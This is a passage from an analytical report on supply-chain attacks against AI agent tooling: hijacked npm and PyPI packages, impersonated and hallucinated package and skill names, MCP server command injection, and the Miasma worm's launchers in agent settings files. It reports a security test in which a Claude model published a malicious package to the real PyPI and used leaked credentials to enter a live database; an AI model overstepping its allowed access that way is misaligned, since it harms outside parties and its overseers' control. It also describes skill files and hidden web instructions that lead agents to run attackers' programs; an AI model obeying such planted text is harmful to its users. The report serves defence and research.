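MCP servers often exist to call a company's web service, and axios is a library for making such calls. If a server's dependencies included axios with an open version range, anyone who installed that server for the first time during those three hours could have received the trojan. The client passes the server's environment variables to `npx`, and npm's install scripts inherit them, so the malware could have read the server's API key before the server started.

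Someone who had used the server before was probably safer, because `npx` normally reuses an installed copy that still fits the request. But this reuse also means that if a malicious package runs each time a program imports it, a copy installed during the attack will keep running after the registry withdraws the release.

GitLab's *GMS-2026-68* (2026), a vulnerability database entry, covers several versions of `@shadanai/openclaw`, an npm package that has the name of an AI agent, OpenClaw, in its own. These versions contained copies of the malware from the axios attack, so users could receive it without installing axios from npm, and npm's removal of plain-crypto-js would not have deleted these copies. GitLab advises treating the whole package as malicious.

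Hijacking other libraries could give an attacker access to even more plugins. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 8,060 MCP servers, using listings collected from six online markets over 14 days. It found that servers written in the same language tend to depend on the same few libraries. Java servers overwhelmingly use Spring, a web application framework. TypeScript servers rely on zod and Python servers on pydantic, which both check that incoming data has the expected form.

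Guo and colleagues credit zod and pydantic with making servers safer against bad input. Go and Rust servers share no equivalent library and check their input by hand. But if an attacker hijacked zod, the malware could reach a large share of TypeScript servers at once, including those whose authors were otherwise careful.

The study also found that 21.9% of the servers, or about 1,765, had not been updated for more than a year. It classes these as a risk because nobody is fixing their bugs. An abandoned server can also pull in new malware through its version ranges, and there may be no maintainer to notice.

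### Chalk and debug, September 2025

The shared library can also be the official software for building MCP servers. On September 8, 2025, an attacker used one maintainer's npm account to publish malicious versions of 18 packages that together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. They included chalk, which colours text in a terminal, and debug, which prints diagnostic messages.

According to Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP*, the attack could reach plugins through the official TypeScript SDK, which developers use to build MCP servers. The compromised packages were indirect dependencies of the SDK. One of them, debug, comes with Express, a web framework that the SDK uses. Any server built with the SDK was therefore potentially exposed, even if its author had never heard of debug.

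Stacklok scanned MCP servers on npm and concluded that "a significant percentage were at risk". It gives no number and no list of servers, so the scan is better evidence that hijacked packages can reach MCP servers than of how much harm they did. The harm was probably small, because the malware targeted cryptocurrency wallets and most MCP servers have nothing to do with those. Malware that stole API keys could have reached the servers the same way.

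Stacklok recommends pinning direct dependencies, and warns that even a narrow range such as `~1.2.3` would have let in this malware, because the attackers published it as bug-fix releases. Pinning direct dependencies is not enough for most MCP servers, because debug is a transitive dependency and pinning the SDK does not fix debug's version.

Stacklok also tells users to empty npm's cache with `npm cache clean --force`. This removes the downloaded archives, but `npx` keeps its installed packages in a separate folder called `_npx`. Users have to delete that folder too to remove a bad version completely.

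Stacklok says server maintainers should publish a new version even if they don't think the attack affected them. This helps if the server's build combines all its dependencies into one file or a container image, because a build made during the attack could contain the malware permanently. It does little for an ordinary npm package, because each user downloads the dependencies separately.

### MemTensor: the plugin itself

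MemTensor develops MemOS, an open-source memory system for language models and agents. Its npm package `@memtensor/memos-cloud-openclaw-plugin` connects OpenClaw to a MemTensor memory service. Before the agent works on a prompt, the plugin looks up relevant memories, and afterwards it stores new ones. A related Python package, MemoryOS, is on PyPI.

On September 23, 2026, malicious versions of the MemTensor plugin and MemoryOS appeared. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) lists versions 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25 of the plugin and version 2.0.34 of MemoryOS. Plugin versions 0.1.22 and 0.1.24 were clean. The Taiwanese news report *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026) suggests that the attackers alternated between malicious and clean versions because they were testing their malware.

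The attackers got their publishing tokens from MemTensor's release process. A GitHub workflow that publishes a package needs access to the registry token, so anyone who can change the workflow can make it expose the token. *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the attackers repeatedly created and deleted short-lived branches to get the npm token, and used unsigned commits outside the main branch to get the PyPI token. According to 林, the commits came from a maintainer's GitHub account, but Antipov reports that nobody has confirmed how the attackers got write access.

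The attackers tied the malware, called sckit, to things the packages' users were bound to do, rather than to an install script. In the plugin, a small piece of JavaScript launched it whenever OpenClaw's gateway started and whenever the plugin recalled a memory. In MemoryOS, it ran when a program imported the `memos` module.

sckit searched the home folder and the environment for credentials. Its targets included tokens for npm, PyPI, GitHub and GitLab, AWS keys, SSH keys, and keys for services such as Hugging Face, Slack and Stripe. The plugin's launcher handed it the environment of the OpenClaw process directly. During a recall, it also passed on the text of the user's prompt, in an environment variable of its own. People paste customer records, error logs and sometimes passwords into prompts, so the attackers could have received secrets that were never in a file.

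sckit also contained code for publishing infected versions of other packages with the tokens it stole. Antipov reports that researchers had found no sign of it spreading this way.

### What a compiled program hides

JavaScript and Python packages normally contain source code that a reviewer can read, but sckit was written in Go and distributed as compiled machine code. The npm package held the compiled programs in a hidden folder, and the packages together covered Windows, macOS and Linux. A reviewer who read all of the plugin's JavaScript would have seen that it started another program and passed it the environment and the prompt. The code that carried out the theft was in the compiled file, which is unreadable in a text editor.

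Scanners that look for suspicious patterns in JavaScript or Python have the same difficulty. They may find the line that starts the program, but legitimate packages also start compiled programs, often for speed. Go makes the problem worse because it builds most of the libraries a program needs into one large file, so the attackers' functions are mixed in with thousands of ordinary ones.

Specialists can still analyse such a file. Researchers recovered function names from sckit, including `recursivePublish`, and found templates for infecting GitHub workflows. But according to SafeDep's analysis, quoted by The Hacker News, sckit also accepted signed instructions from the attackers' server. Even a complete analysis of the file therefore could not show what the attackers might send later.

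The launcher was the easiest part to catch. A memory plugin that connects to a remote service has no obvious reason to start a program from a hidden folder, let alone pass it every environment variable. A reviewer comparing version 0.1.21 with 0.1.20 could have noticed this without understanding the compiled file.

### Distance from the user

The two attacks differ in who could have stopped them and how:

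| | axios | MemTensor |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the package | Often the author of another package in the dependency tree | The OpenClaw user, or the developer who imported MemoryOS |
| What started the malware | An install script | Starting OpenClaw, recalling a memory or importing the Python module |
| What it could read | The user's files and the environment of the install process | The user's files, the environment of the agent or program, and prompts in OpenClaw |
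| How long detection took | npm removed it after about 3 hours | Socket described it publicly after about 7 hours |

A version pin in the plugin's configuration would have protected users from the MemTensor attack, since anyone who had pinned version 0.1.20 would not have received 0.1.21. The same kind of pin would not have stopped the axios or LiteLLM attacks.

The detection times in the table measure slightly different things. 林 dates the MemTensor releases to between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC, and Zanki (2026) published Socket's findings at 09:16 in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*. PyPI had quarantined MemoryOS by the time The Hacker News reported on the attack that day, but the malicious npm versions were still available. According to Antipov, they were gone by September 28, when npm listed 0.1.24 as the latest version. A one-day cooldown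 would have lasted until after either attack was detected, but for the MemTensor plugin it might have ended before npm removed the malware.

### What disabling install scripts stops

npm has a setting, `ignore-scripts`, that stops packages from running code while npm installs them. It would have stopped the axios attack completely. plain-crypto-js would still have arrived on the computer, but axios never imported it, so its code would have stayed unused.

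It would also have stopped the hijack of cline, a coding agent, in February 2026. Corgea's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* explains that the attacker's only substantive change to the command-line version was an added install script. For about eight hours, the script installed OpenClaw on the computers of people who installed cline. The damage was limited because OpenClaw is legitimate software, but the attacker could have installed anything.

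The `ignore-scripts` setting does not block code that runs after installation. Antipov notes that it did not stop sckit, which waited for OpenClaw to start. The malicious versions of chalk and debug ran when a program imported them. The Hacker News' *14 Trojanized npm Packages Drop RedC2 4.0 Linux Backdoor With AI-Assisted C2* (2026) describes another set of npm packages that launch a Linux backdoor on import. An attacker who expects users to turn off install scripts can move the malware into code that the program loads. With an MCP server, this delays the attack by only moments.

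At the time of the axios attack, npm ran dependencies' install scripts by default. pnpm, an alternative to npm, has blocked them by default since version 10, released in January 2025, though a project can list packages as exceptions. Developers who use pnpm do not get this protection for plugins configured to run with `npx`, because `npx` is part of npm and follows npm's settings.

Blocking the scripts can break packages that need them. Puppeteer, a library for controlling a web browser, uses one to download the browser, and some database libraries use one to fetch or compile a component for the user's system. A plugin that depends on such a package may fail to start, and its user may not know why. pnpm's list of exceptions works better for a software team that can decide once for the whole project than for a plugin's user, who would have to judge packages they have never heard of.

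Containers can limit malware that starts later, and Stacklok, whose own product runs MCP servers in containers, recommends them for that reason. A server in a container can read only the files and environment variables that the user gives it, and the user can restrict which addresses it contacts. An MCP server can be isolated this way because it runs as a separate process. The MemTensor plugin ran inside OpenClaw's gateway process. A container around OpenClaw would have protected the rest of the computer, but the agent's credentials and the user's prompts would have been in the container with the malware.

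## Packages under borrowed or unclaimed names: postmark-mcp and a package that did not exist

The attackers in the LiteLLM, axios and MemTensor cases first had to gain someone else's publishing access. It is easier to publish a new package under a name that people or AI models will mistake for something they trust. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, notes that anyone with an email address can register packages on npm or PyPI, and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

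### Four ways to mislead with a name

Typosquatting means registering a package name one or two characters away from a popular one and waiting for someone to mistype the popular name. The term comes from phishing, in which fraudsters register slightly misspelled web domains, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Hallucinations Create “Slopsquatting” Supply Chain Threat*.

Attackers can impersonate a company without misspelling anything, by publishing a package under the name of the company or its product. OSV's *MAL-2026-6415* (2026) describes an npm package called anthropic-claude-latest. Its publisher presented it as an official wrapper for Anthropic's software, but it contained none of Anthropic's code and downloaded files from one of four servers listed in its code.

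Dependency confusion exploits the names of companies' private packages. If a company keeps a package called acme-billing in its own registry and an attacker publishes a public package with the same name, the company's installer may download the attacker's package instead. The researcher Alex Birsan disclosed the technique in 2021. Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, describes how Birsan gave his public packages high version numbers and made them report back when someone installed them.

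Slopsquatting means registering package names that language models invent. A model writes code by predicting likely text, without looking up each package, so it sometimes recommends one that nobody has published. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security documented this kind of attack in 2023. Nesbitt traces the word to a conversation with Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation in April 2025. ("Slop" is slang for low-quality AI output.)

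### postmark-mcp was never Postmark's package

Postmark is ActiveCampaign's email delivery service. Its MCP server lets an agent send emails and use templates. In September 2025 the server's code was on GitHub, but the name postmark-mcp was unclaimed on npm. A developer with the npm username phanpak copied the code and published it on npm under that name.

The early versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16, released on September 17, added one line of code that put an address at giftshop.club in the BCC field of every email the server sent. This gave the developer a hidden copy of each message, including any password resets and invoices.

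Some news reports gave the impression that an official or long-established product had turned malicious. Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* describes an infection in a popular server that forwarded emails "for months". Koi, the security company that discovered the hidden copies, is partly responsible for the confusion. In its report, Koi speculates at length about why a respectable developer would betray loyal users, but it also states that the developer took the code from Postmark's official repository, and it calls the result "classic impersonation".

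Postmark stated that it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident, so the package was an impersonation from its first version, including the versions that did no harm.

The developer also spent much less time building trust than Koi suggests. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the first upload to September 15, only two days before the malicious version, and counts 1,643 downloads in total. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, based on 1,500 downloads a week and an assumption that 20% were in active use. Koi admits this is guesswork.

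The real number was probably far lower. *npx Confusion*, Eriksen's 2026 analysis for the security company Aikido, reports that every new npm release gets 60 to 100 downloads from security scanners and mirrors. The developer published at least 16 versions, so scanners and mirrors alone would account for 960 to 1,600 of the 1,643 downloads.

### Why a hidden copy matches no malware signature

A malware signature is a recognisable feature of known malicious code, such as a file's hash or the address of an attacker's server. Scanners also look for suspicious behaviour, such as an install script that downloads a program or code that searches for SSH keys. postmark-mcp did none of this. It was a package for sending email, and BCC is an ordinary part of an email.

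The usual ways of limiting a program would not have helped much either. The server needed the user's Postmark key to work, and Postmark itself delivered the hidden copies, so a container that allowed connections only to Postmark would have let them through. A user who approved each email in the client would have seen the recipients the model had chosen, but not the one the server added afterwards.

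The extra line was suspicious only because of what users expected the server to do. Koi's software flagged it by comparing version 1.0.16's behaviour with that of earlier versions. Anyone who compared the package with Postmark's repository could also have found it, but the npm package did not link to that repository. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*, an automated scan of version 1.0.9, lists a missing source repository among its warnings.

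The attack also lasted longer than the three-day cooldown that would have stopped the malicious LiteLLM release. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) appeared on September 25, eight days after version 1.0.16, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) followed a day later. Until then, an audit against lists of known malware would have found nothing. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi asked about it, but installed copies remained.

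### Cloned skills that turned malicious after six days

In July 2026 another attacker used a borrowed name to distribute skills. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how the attacker copied Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a new GitHub organisation called getpaperclipai (the real one is paperclipai). On July 5 the copied skills appeared on skills.sh, a public directory run by the software company Vercel. At that point they were identical to the originals.

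On July 11 the attacker added a file of installation instructions in seven places. An agent that followed them would download a program from the attacker's server, run it and delete it. On macOS or Linux the program looked for credentials in 127 places. In the instructions, the attacker described the malicious copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned agents not to use the genuine npm package.

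The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. They referred the agent to the installation file only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, so someone who read only the main files would have missed the malicious command. Splitting long instructions into several files is normal for skills, because it lets the agent load only what it needs.

The same attacker also published two Python packages with similar credential-stealing code. Researchers reported the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. The malicious skills stayed up for 22 days and reached the directory's trending list. Part of the reason is probably that the Python packages contained the stealing code itself, while the skills contained only instructions and a command to fetch it.

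By August 2 the directory showed more than 1.7 million installs across the group of skills. Zenity warns that installs do not correspond to individual users, and the number of victims is unknown. The counter also warrants caution because one skill already showed 2,264 installs on the day it first appeared. Vercel and GitHub removed everything within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

A review on July 5 would have found nothing wrong with the skills' text. Pinning the commit that day would have kept the harmless version, but the user would still have depended on an impostor for every later update. Unlike in a takeover of a genuine skill's repository, the owner's name was wrong from the start.

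### A package that existed only in the instructions

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what can happen when instructions contain an unclaimed package name. In a security exercise, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of information. The model found the company's setup instructions for new developers, which included a step to install a nonexistent Python package from PyPI.

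Claude worked out that the fictional company's machines would install a package published under that name. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access. As a result, the malicious package Claude uploaded went to the real PyPI. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it.

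Anthropic later criticised the model's behaviour as reckless and concluded that all 15 systems probably belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them. None of the systems was following the instructions, which were written for fictional readers. One scanner still leaked its credentials, and Claude used them to get into that company's live database.

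The incident therefore doesn't show how many developers would install a package because a setup guide mentions it. Claude settled on its plan within about 70 actions but needed roughly 1,400 to publish the package, mostly because it struggled to get an email address that PyPI would accept. It never had to show any right to the name, which shows how little protects a name nobody owns.

### Skills that tell agents to run unregistered packages

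Real instructions also contain package names that nobody owns. In January 2026, Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* reported that 237 GitHub repositories referred to react-codeshift, an npm package that nobody had ever published. The name looks like a blend of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

Eriksen traced it to a single commit from October 2025, which added 47 skills written by a language model. At least two of them included the command `npx react-codeshift`. Other people copied the skills into their own repositories, and one translated them into Japanese, but nobody noticed that the command could not work. Eriksen registered the name with an empty package before an attacker could.

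The empty package had about 74 downloads on its first day and one to four on each of the following days. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents carrying out the skills' instructions. This is plausible, but with such small numbers it is hard to rule out curious people or an occasional scanner.

People also make this mistake without help from a model, because an npm package can install a command whose name differs from the package's. For example, the package dependency-cruiser provides a command called `depcruise`. Where dependency-cruiser is installed, `npx depcruise` runs the right program. Elsewhere, npx searches the registry for a package called depcruise, which may belong to anyone. Lupin & Holmes' *npx Used Confusion and It’s Super Effective* (2026) calls this npx confusion and treats it as a form of dependency confusion.

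Eriksen and Aikido registered 128 such names, 14 of them in July 2025 and the rest the following January. By then the packages had 121,539 downloads. Three names accounted for 79% of them:

| Command people ran with npx | Package that provides it | Downloads of Aikido's placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| `openapi-generator-cli` | `@openapitools/openapi-generator-cli` | 48,356 |
| `cucumber-js` | `@cucumber/cucumber` | 32,110 |
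| `depcruise` | `dependency-cruiser` | 15,637 |

These figures are far too high to come only from scanners. An attacker with the same names could have run code on many machines. npm blocks new names that closely resemble existing ones, and it refused some of Eriksen's requests for that reason, but it accepted these. SafeDep reports that npm rejected a warning about the problem in 2024 because npx was behaving as documented. SafeDep also lists 21 packages that one npm user has since published, including some under unclaimed command names.

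### How often models invent names

Churilov gave five models, released between October 2025 and March 2026, almost 40,000 programming questions each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several AI companies. Newer models may invent fewer packages.

Few people seem to be exploiting this yet. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (about 1%) had an owner six months later, and Churilov found evidence of malware in only one of those packages. However, the models also suggested at least 23 names that had once hosted malware.

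Models do worse with skills. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent 15,000 requests to 12 models and agents. On average, more than a third of the distinct skill names the systems recommended did not exist. This figure is not directly comparable with Churilov's, because Yuan and colleagues counted each name once, however often a model recommended it. Many of their requests also came from forum posts for which no suitable skill may exist.

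Yuan and colleagues then tested whether an agent would install one of the invented skills. They published a harmless skill on GitHub under the name classification-model-builder, which Claude Code had repeatedly made up. Claude Code recommended the skill again and, when asked to install it, found their repository and installed it from there. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) similarly got several coding assistants to download repositories under invented names that an outsider could register. They also got OpenClaw and two similar agents to fetch skills under such names.

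### Checking the owner as well as the name

Pinning a version does not correct a wrong package name. A user who pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have avoided the hidden copies, but would still have run a stranger's code with their Postmark key. Anyone who first installed the package on September 18 and pinned it would have kept the malicious version.

A version pin is even less useful when the package name is unregistered. If a skill contains the command `npx react-codeshift@1.0.0`, an attacker only has to publish malware under that name as version 1.0.0. A hash would stop this, but nobody can compute one until the package exists.

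Checking that a package exists is not enough either, because the check succeeds as soon as an attacker registers the name. Yuan and colleagues reduced the rate of invented skill names from 40.8% to 3.2% by giving four models a list of real skills to choose from. If an attacker's skill were on that list, the models could still recommend it.

Checking who owns the package works better. Postmark advises users to avoid any package in its name that its official documentation doesn't list, which would have exposed postmark-mcp at once. Checking the developer's reputation would not have helped, because Koi found a real name and a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects.

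Provenance helps only if the user knows which repository to expect. The attacker behind the Paperclip clones used Trusted Publishing to upload one of the Python packages from their own GitHub workflow, so a check that the upload came from that workflow would have passed.

An allow list, which lets users install only approved packages, can spare each user this work. It blocks an invented name unless someone approves it without checking. The list has to include the package name in the arguments, because approving only the command `npx` would allow every package on npm. It also has to record the right publisher, or an impostor's package could be approved. For commands that should already be installed, Eriksen recommends `npx --no-install`, which makes npx fail instead of searching the registry.

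Companies and registries can also reserve names before an attacker takes them. Postmark could have prevented this impersonation by publishing a placeholder on npm. npm also offers scopes, name prefixes such as `@openapitools/` that only their owner can publish under. Four of the nonexistent names that all five of Churilov's models produced were in the Ember project's scope, so outsiders could not register them.

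PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names. When Churilov sent PyPI an earlier set of names that all five models had invented, 41 were still available to register. Yuan and colleagues want skill registries to reserve names as well. They found 5,669 invented names, which is too many to predict in full. But in a smaller test with seven models and agents, the 500 most common names covered 57% of the invented recommendations. Filters for spelling mistakes would help much less, because only 9.3% of the invented skill names were close enough to a real one to be caught.

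## Commands in configuration files: the MCP launch dispute and the Miasma worm

The cloned Paperclip skills did no harm until an agent followed their instructions and ran a command. But many clients automatically run the commands they find in certain settings files, so an attacker who can write to one of those files doesn't need an agent to follow instructions. In 2026 researchers and attackers got such commands into settings through web forms, hidden instructions on websites and commits that looked like routine maintenance.

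### A setting that starts a program

An MCP client starts a local server by running the command in the server's configuration entry as a subprocess. The client and server then communicate through STDIO, a transport named after standard input and output, the text channels a program normally has.

Most developers leave the launch to an official MCP SDK, a library for building MCP software. The SDK does not check that the command will start an MCP server. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that the operating system runs the command even if it won't start a server, and the SDK returns an error only afterwards. A command that deletes the user's files would finish before the error appeared.

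This is harmless if the user or someone the user trusts wrote the entry. The security company Cantina warns about products that let a model, data from a user or a writable configuration file influence the command. Each gives outsiders a way to start programs on the machine.

### Why approving npx approves every package

Flowise is a tool for building AI agents in a web browser. Users can add MCP servers, which run on the machine that hosts Flowise. The developers knew this was risky, so they allowed only certain commands and removed special characters. The allowed commands included `npx`, which many MCP servers need.

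OX Security got past the check with npx's `-c` option, which makes npx run whatever command follows it. Flowise has since added checks on such options. But Obsidian Security's *1-Click RCE in Flowise (CVE-2026-40933)* describes an attack that needs no unusual option. The attacker publishes a package and enters its name, and npx downloads and runs it. The attacker can also enter a GitHub repository or another git address. Obsidian calls this "valid MCP usage", because Flowise meant to let users start servers this way. Both findings share CVE-2026-40933.

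A filter can recognise a suspicious option but can't identify a malicious package by its name. A rule that approves `npx` therefore approves everything on npm and any git repository the machine can reach. `uvx` has the same problem, and `python` and `node` can run code passed to them as an argument. An allow list is useful only if it covers the whole command.

### What OX found in April 2026

OX's researchers began with GPT Researcher, an AI research tool that let users configure their own MCP server. They found that any command they entered ran on the tool's server. They first suspected LangChain, a framework that GPT Researcher uses to connect to MCP, but traced the behaviour to the official SDK underneath it. They then looked for other products that passed users' input to the same SDK function.

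OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* lists ten affected products. These seven show how differently a command could get in:

| Product | Who could supply the command | Status in the report |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | A logged-in user who entered an MCP configuration | Patched |
| Bisheng | A logged-in user, but anyone could register | Patched |
| DocsGPT | Someone who changed the connection type in a network request | Patched |
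| Agent Zero | Anyone who could reach the web interface | Reported |
| Jaaz | Anyone who could reach the web interface | Reported |
| Upsonic | Someone who used an allowed `npx` or `npm` command | Warning |
| Windsurf | The owner of a website that the agent read | Reported |

Three of the ten had a patch. (The report gives Bisheng and Jaaz the same vulnerability number, apparently by mistake.)

The LiteLLM flaw is separate from the March 2026 malware. It was a mistake in the genuine product, and an attacker needed an account to exploit it. Version pins and provenance checks would not have helped, because the vulnerable code was what the maintainers had meant to publish.

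Hiding the STDIO option in the interface did not prevent attacks either. The web form of Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, offered only remote MCP connections, but its server still accepted STDIO entries. OX changed the connection type in the request and ran a command on Letta's production machines. LangFlow, another agent-building tool, gave a session token to anyone who opened the page, so attackers needed no account. OX found more than 915 LangFlow installations on the public internet.

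Windsurf, an AI code editor, was vulnerable to prompt injection. A website could give its agent hidden instructions to add a server to the editor's MCP configuration file. Windsurf changed the file without showing the user what it was adding and started the new server immediately. According to CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026), most other editors ask the user before making such a change. In its summary, OX lists both Windsurf and Cursor as open to attacks that need no click, but later says that such an attack worked only in Windsurf.

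OX also submitted a malicious test entry to 11 MCP registries, the directories where users look for servers, and nine accepted it. This is a serious problem with the registries, since users copy commands from the listings into their clients. It is weaker evidence about the SDK, because a registry that doesn't check entries would also list a harmful package with an ordinary `npx` command.

The headline figures of 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers also need careful reading, because many programs use the SDK only to start commands their own developers wrote, and downloading one of these exposes nobody. OX counted a little over 7,000 publicly accessible servers. The strongest evidence that the problem affects real companies is that OX ran commands on six live platforms.

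### Who should restrict the command

OX asked Anthropic to change the SDK and suggested several ways to do it. Developers could define the permitted commands in advance and let users choose only among them. The SDK could also require developers to set an option called `allow_unsafe_command_execution` before it accepted any other command. CSO Online reports that OX also proposed a default filter to block high-risk programs such as `bash`, `powershell`, `curl` and `rm`. OX argues that one change in the SDK would protect every product built on it. Its researchers told ITPro, in *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them cannot be expected to find the problem separately.

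Anthropic declined, telling OX in a statement quoted by ITPro that "We do not consider this a valid security vulnerability" because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". OX also reports that Anthropic regards the STDIO design as a secure default and holds developers responsible for cleaning input. The makers of LangChain and FastMCP, two other frameworks with the same behaviour, took a similar position.

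Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* gives the reasoning in more general terms. When a client starts a server, the SDK does not try to protect either program from the other, because "a malicious server already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". Anyone who wants to run the server with fewer privileges has to enforce that outside the SDK, whose STDIO transport "is not a sandbox".

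Anthropic's statement about user permission fits a code editor, where the agent proposes a configuration change and the user can refuse. It does not fit LangFlow, where a stranger could send the command over the internet and the machine's owner never saw a prompt. But the argument about responsibility does cover LangFlow. Python has functions for starting programs, and when a web application passes a stranger's text to them, the vulnerability is in the application, not in Python.

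OX's default filter would not have solved the problem. The Flowise bypass used `npx`, which is not on OX's proposed blocklist, and the SDK could hardly block it without breaking many MCP servers. Allowing only a fixed list of complete commands would protect a hosted service much better, but it suits a desktop client less well because users expect to add their own servers.

The proposed "unsafe" option is more persuasive. It wouldn't stop an attacker by itself, but a developer would have to notice that a web form was about to control which program runs. Existing applications would need a small change, which seems reasonable given how many separate teams made the same mistake. Anthropic is right that the SDK does what its designers intended, but OX has shown that the intended behaviour is easy to misuse. According to ITPro, Anthropic updated its security policy after OX's report to advise caution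 with STDIO adapters.

### mcp-remote: a command inside a web address

Some clients could start only local MCP servers, so people needed a helper program to use a remote one. Many chose mcp-remote, an npm package that the client starts through STDIO and that passes messages to and from the remote server.

In July 2025 the security company JFrog disclosed a flaw in mcp-remote, CVE-2025-6514. When a remote server requires a login, it sends mcp-remote the address of the login page, and mcp-remote opens that page in the user's browser. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 did not properly check the address before passing it to the operating system. On Windows, the library that opened the browser used PowerShell, which runs typed commands, so a malicious server could put a command in the address and PowerShell would run it on the user's machine. On macOS and Linux, an attacker could start programs but had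 less control over what those programs did.

The user's configuration was correct throughout. It named `npx`, the genuine mcp-remote package and a server address, so even an allow list that checked the complete entry would have accepted it. The dangerous subprocess started two steps later, in response to data from the network.

Version pins and lock files, which would have blocked the malicious LiteLLM release, could make this case worse by keeping a vulnerable version in place. Users needed to upgrade to version 0.1.16, which fixed the flaw. An audit would have found the problem once the vulnerability was public, if it covered the packages npx had fetched and not only the user's own projects.

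### The worms that led to Miasma

OX placed commands in configuration files to demonstrate a risk. By June 2026, criminals were placing them there on a large scale with a worm, a program that spreads from one victim to the next by itself.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes the worm that gave the family its name. Researchers first reported the worm in September 2025. Shai-Hulud steals access tokens from developers' accounts and uses them to publish malicious packages. Anyone who installs one of these packages may have their own tokens stolen, which the worm uses to spread further. According to the security company Akamai, a new variant appeared in May 2026, followed by GitHub repositories containing the worm's source code. Other criminals could then adapt the worm.

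Miasma is a later member of the family. Dataminr, which sells alerts about security threats, traces the worm's activity from May 29 and counts 32 infected npm packages from Red Hat and 57 from other publishers. Those 57 packages had more than 286 malicious versions in total.

In the June 3 wave, the npm packages started the malware through a file called `binding.gyp`. npm uses such files to compile components written in languages like C++. If a package contains one and defines no install script, npm starts the compiler tool automatically, and that tool can run commands in the file. Scanners that looked only for install scripts in `package.json` therefore missed the malware. npm's `ignore-scripts` setting should still have blocked this, because npm treats the automatic build as an install script.

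### A commit with five ways to start

On the same day, the worm also wrote directly to GitHub repositories, where `ignore-scripts` made no difference. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* examines a commit to mantine-datatable, a library for displaying tables on web pages. Its title was "chore: update dependencies", but it updated none. It added a 4.3-megabyte program, `.github/setup.js`, and five ways to start it:

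| File | Tool | When the program starts |
|---|---|---|
| `.claude/settings.json` | Claude Code | A session begins |
| `.gemini/settings.json` | Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent | A session begins |
| `.cursor/rules/setup.mdc` | Cursor | The agent follows an instruction to run it |
| `.vscode/tasks.json` | VS Code | The user opens the folder |
| `package.json` | npm | Someone runs the project's tests |

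Only the Cursor file depends on the agent following an instruction to run the program, which the file describes as necessary to set up the project. The other four use ordinary features that start a command directly. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* also found launchers elsewhere in the campaign for Composer and Bundler, which install packages for PHP and Ruby.

The program decrypted the worm and downloaded Bun, an alternative to Node.js, to run it. The worm searched for credentials for cloud services, npm and GitHub, and uploaded what it found to public GitHub repositories the attackers had created. It then used stolen GitHub tokens to add the same kind of files to other repositories. The same commit reached mantine-datatable and four related projects within 49 seconds. SafeDep could not establish how the attackers first got access to that maintainer's account.

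A GitHub search by SafeDep found 123 repositories with the Claude Code and Gemini launchers. The real number was probably higher, because the search covers only default branches. One of the repositories was Microsoft's durabletask, where the attackers used a real contributor's token and dated the commit to 2020. Git lets the author of a commit set its date, so a waiting period based on commit dates would have accepted it as six years old.

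Dataminr reports that 73 Microsoft repositories were disabled as a result of the attack. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) attributes the same number to a successor called Hades and describes the repositories as ones the worm reached. Fewer may have contained malicious files if some went offline as a precaution.

Accounts also differ on whether users had to approve the hooks before they ran. Fogel writes that several run without a prompt. SafeDep's later article says that most of these tools first ask whether the user trusts the folder, but only once, and that developers click through without reading. The prompt offers little protection for a project the user already works on, because they may have trusted the folder months before the malicious commit. A routine download of the latest changes then brings in a new command.

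### Deleting the package leaves the launcher

`npm uninstall` deletes a package from the folder where npm keeps a project's dependencies. Miasma's launchers are in other folders, so they remain after the package is removed. Git treats them as part of the project's source code, so a colleague who downloads the repository gets them without installing the package. In the mantine-datatable case, the published npm package was never infected, so there was nothing to uninstall.

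The launchers also make it dangerous to investigate an infection. McMahon found the LiteLLM malware by asking Claude Code to investigate his laptop's strange behaviour. Someone who did the same inside a repository infected with Miasma could restart the worm, because the hook runs when the session starts, before Claude has read anything.

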